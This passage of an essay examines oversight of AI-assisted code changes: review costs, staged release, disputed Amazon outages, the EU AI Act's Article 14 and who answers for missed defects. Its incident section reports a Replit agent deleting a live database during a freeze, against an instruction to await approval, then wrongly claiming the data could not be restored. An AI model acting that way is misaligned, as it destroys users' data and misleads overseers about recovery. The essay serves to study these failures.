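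Senior sign-off costs more than an ordinary review. Suppose a senior engineer's review costs $60 and finds 60 percent of the serious defects that the first reviewer missed. After the first review, 1.2 percent of ordinary changes still contain one. Sign-off therefore saves an average of $36 per change if a defect would cost $5,000, which is less than the review costs, and $360 if a defect would cost $50,000. Requiring sign-off for every AI-assisted change would waste much of the senior engineers' time, and the extra work could make them less careful with the changes where a defect would be expensive.

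In a staged release, a team gives a change to a few users first and watches for problems. If the shop starts with 5 percent of its customers and stops a bad change before anyone else gets it, a $5,000 loss might fall to $250. A review that was worth $40 would then be worth $2. But a staged release helps only with defects that show up quickly. The last-day error in the discount function would stay hidden until a discount code reached its last day, and a security flaw might show no sign until someone exploited it.

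Easy reversal also limits the damage. A team can restore an earlier version of a function in minutes, and can often restore a deleted database if it has kept a backup the agent can't reach. But it can't take back customer records that someone has already copied. Staged release and easy reversal have a large advantage over review because they don't depend on anyone spotting the defect by reading the code.

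### Incidents linked to AI coding tools

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database during a test by Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who runs a community for software companies. The agent came from Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Lemkin's posts, reported by Fortune (2025), the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

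Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its system for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent could only plan. NDTV quoted Masad promising a refund and an investigation.

The agent ran the deletion commands despite an instruction to wait for human approval, and the published accounts do not suggest that Lemkin approved them carelessly. More careful code review would probably not have helped, but a technical barrier between the agent and the live data might have. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, in discussing a database incident, that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

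Automation bias may have affected the recovery. The agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored, but the restore worked. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known more about AI, he would have challenged that answer instead of relying on it.

Amazon disputes the role of AI in a smaller incident in December 2025. The Financial Times linked an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

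The Financial Times reported a second incident, which GeekWire says remains in dispute. Amazon denied that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson said it happened elsewhere in the company.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It evidently thought a second person could help, but this doesn't show that the lack of one caused the interruption. The company's explanation also doesn't rule out a role for the agent, because if an engineer has too much access, an agent working under that engineer's account may have too much as well.

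In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the document listed AI among other factors and described uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established".

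Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have.

By Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error. Amazon has not given the details needed to judge whether this was overreliance, such as whether the engineer could easily have seen that the wiki was out of date. A review of generated code could not have caught the mistake, because Amazon says there was none.

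The reports also differ on what Amazon changed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* draws on internal documents to describe a broader measure, a temporary period of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical retail systems. That would be closer to review by risk, since it depends on what a change could break rather than who or what wrote it.

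Surveys suggest that incidents are common but reveal little about their causes. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies. Eighty-one percent said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. On average, respondents said 35 percent of AI-generated code went into use before their engineers fully understood it. Undo, which sells debugging tools, produced the survey, and the article gives no comparable figures for code written without AI. Large companies have outages anyway, and when most of their code involves AI, most of their outages will have some link to it.

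### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much.

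Most coding assistants fall outside Article 14 because it covers only high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess, or if its use is on a list in the Act. The list includes certain uses in education, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not helping a developer write ordinary software.

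The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for products apply from 2 August 2028.

A general-purpose assistant that also writes code could still come under the rules. Its classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for it, including the uses described in its advertising and instructions. Under the draft guidelines, an assistant that a company presents as suitable for almost anything may count as high-risk unless the company clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

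A team might also use an ordinary coding assistant to build a high-risk system, such as an AI tool that ranks job applicants. Article 14 would then apply to oversight of the ranking tool in use. It would not govern how carefully the developers review the generated code, though other parts of the Act, or other laws, might affect how they test it.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness may do little to prevent automation bias. In Skitka's experiments, teaching students about the bias reduced only their commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Providers must make awareness possible, but the bias occurs in the organizations that use the system, and its causes include working conditions as well as design. A coding tool's seller can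 write clearer prompts, for example, but can't extend a customer's deadlines.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty would be hard to enforce. To prove that someone relied too much on a system, a regulator would need to know the right decision, and in many cases nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

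### Who should answer for a missed defect?

Amazon's explanations of its incidents illustrate a wider dispute. The company blamed user error both times, but also said that an engineer had too much access and that its systems had let a mistake spread. An individual engineer usually does not control either of those things.

One view is that whoever approves a change should answer for it, however the code was written. An AI tool can't be disciplined or feel obliged to do better, and if no person is responsible, people may assume that someone else has checked. A developer can also ask for a smaller change, run another test or refuse to merge. Pilots who felt accountable for their use of automation checked it more, which suggests that responsibility may improve checking.

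The opposing view is that people should answer only for what they can control, a principle that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also adopts. Reviewers often miss silent defects, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. If a company knows this and still relies on one person's approval, it can predict many of the failures it will later blame on that person, while it keeps the benefit of faster work. Blame may also discourage people from reporting their mistakes, which would make p and q harder to estimate.

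Both views allow blaming someone who skips an easy check. They disagree more about a developer who does what the company asked and still misses the defect. Suppose the company expects one developer to approve 40 changes a day, and each takes 24 minutes to review properly. The reviews alone would take 16 hours. The developer could refuse some of the changes, but has little real freedom to do so if managers punish delays. The managers who set the workload have more control over how many defects get through than the developer does.

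Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act requires organizations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A software team could similarly make developers responsible for specific checks that they have the time and skill to do, such as testing the boundary cases in a payment change. Managers would be responsible for the workload, for what agents can access and for whether the team can undo a mistake.

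A company can test whether its reviewers have a fair chance of catching defects by planting some in ordinary changes, with safeguards so that none reach customers. If competent reviewers with a normal workload miss most of the planted defects, the approval step offers little protection, and it would be hard to justify blaming the next reviewer who misses one.
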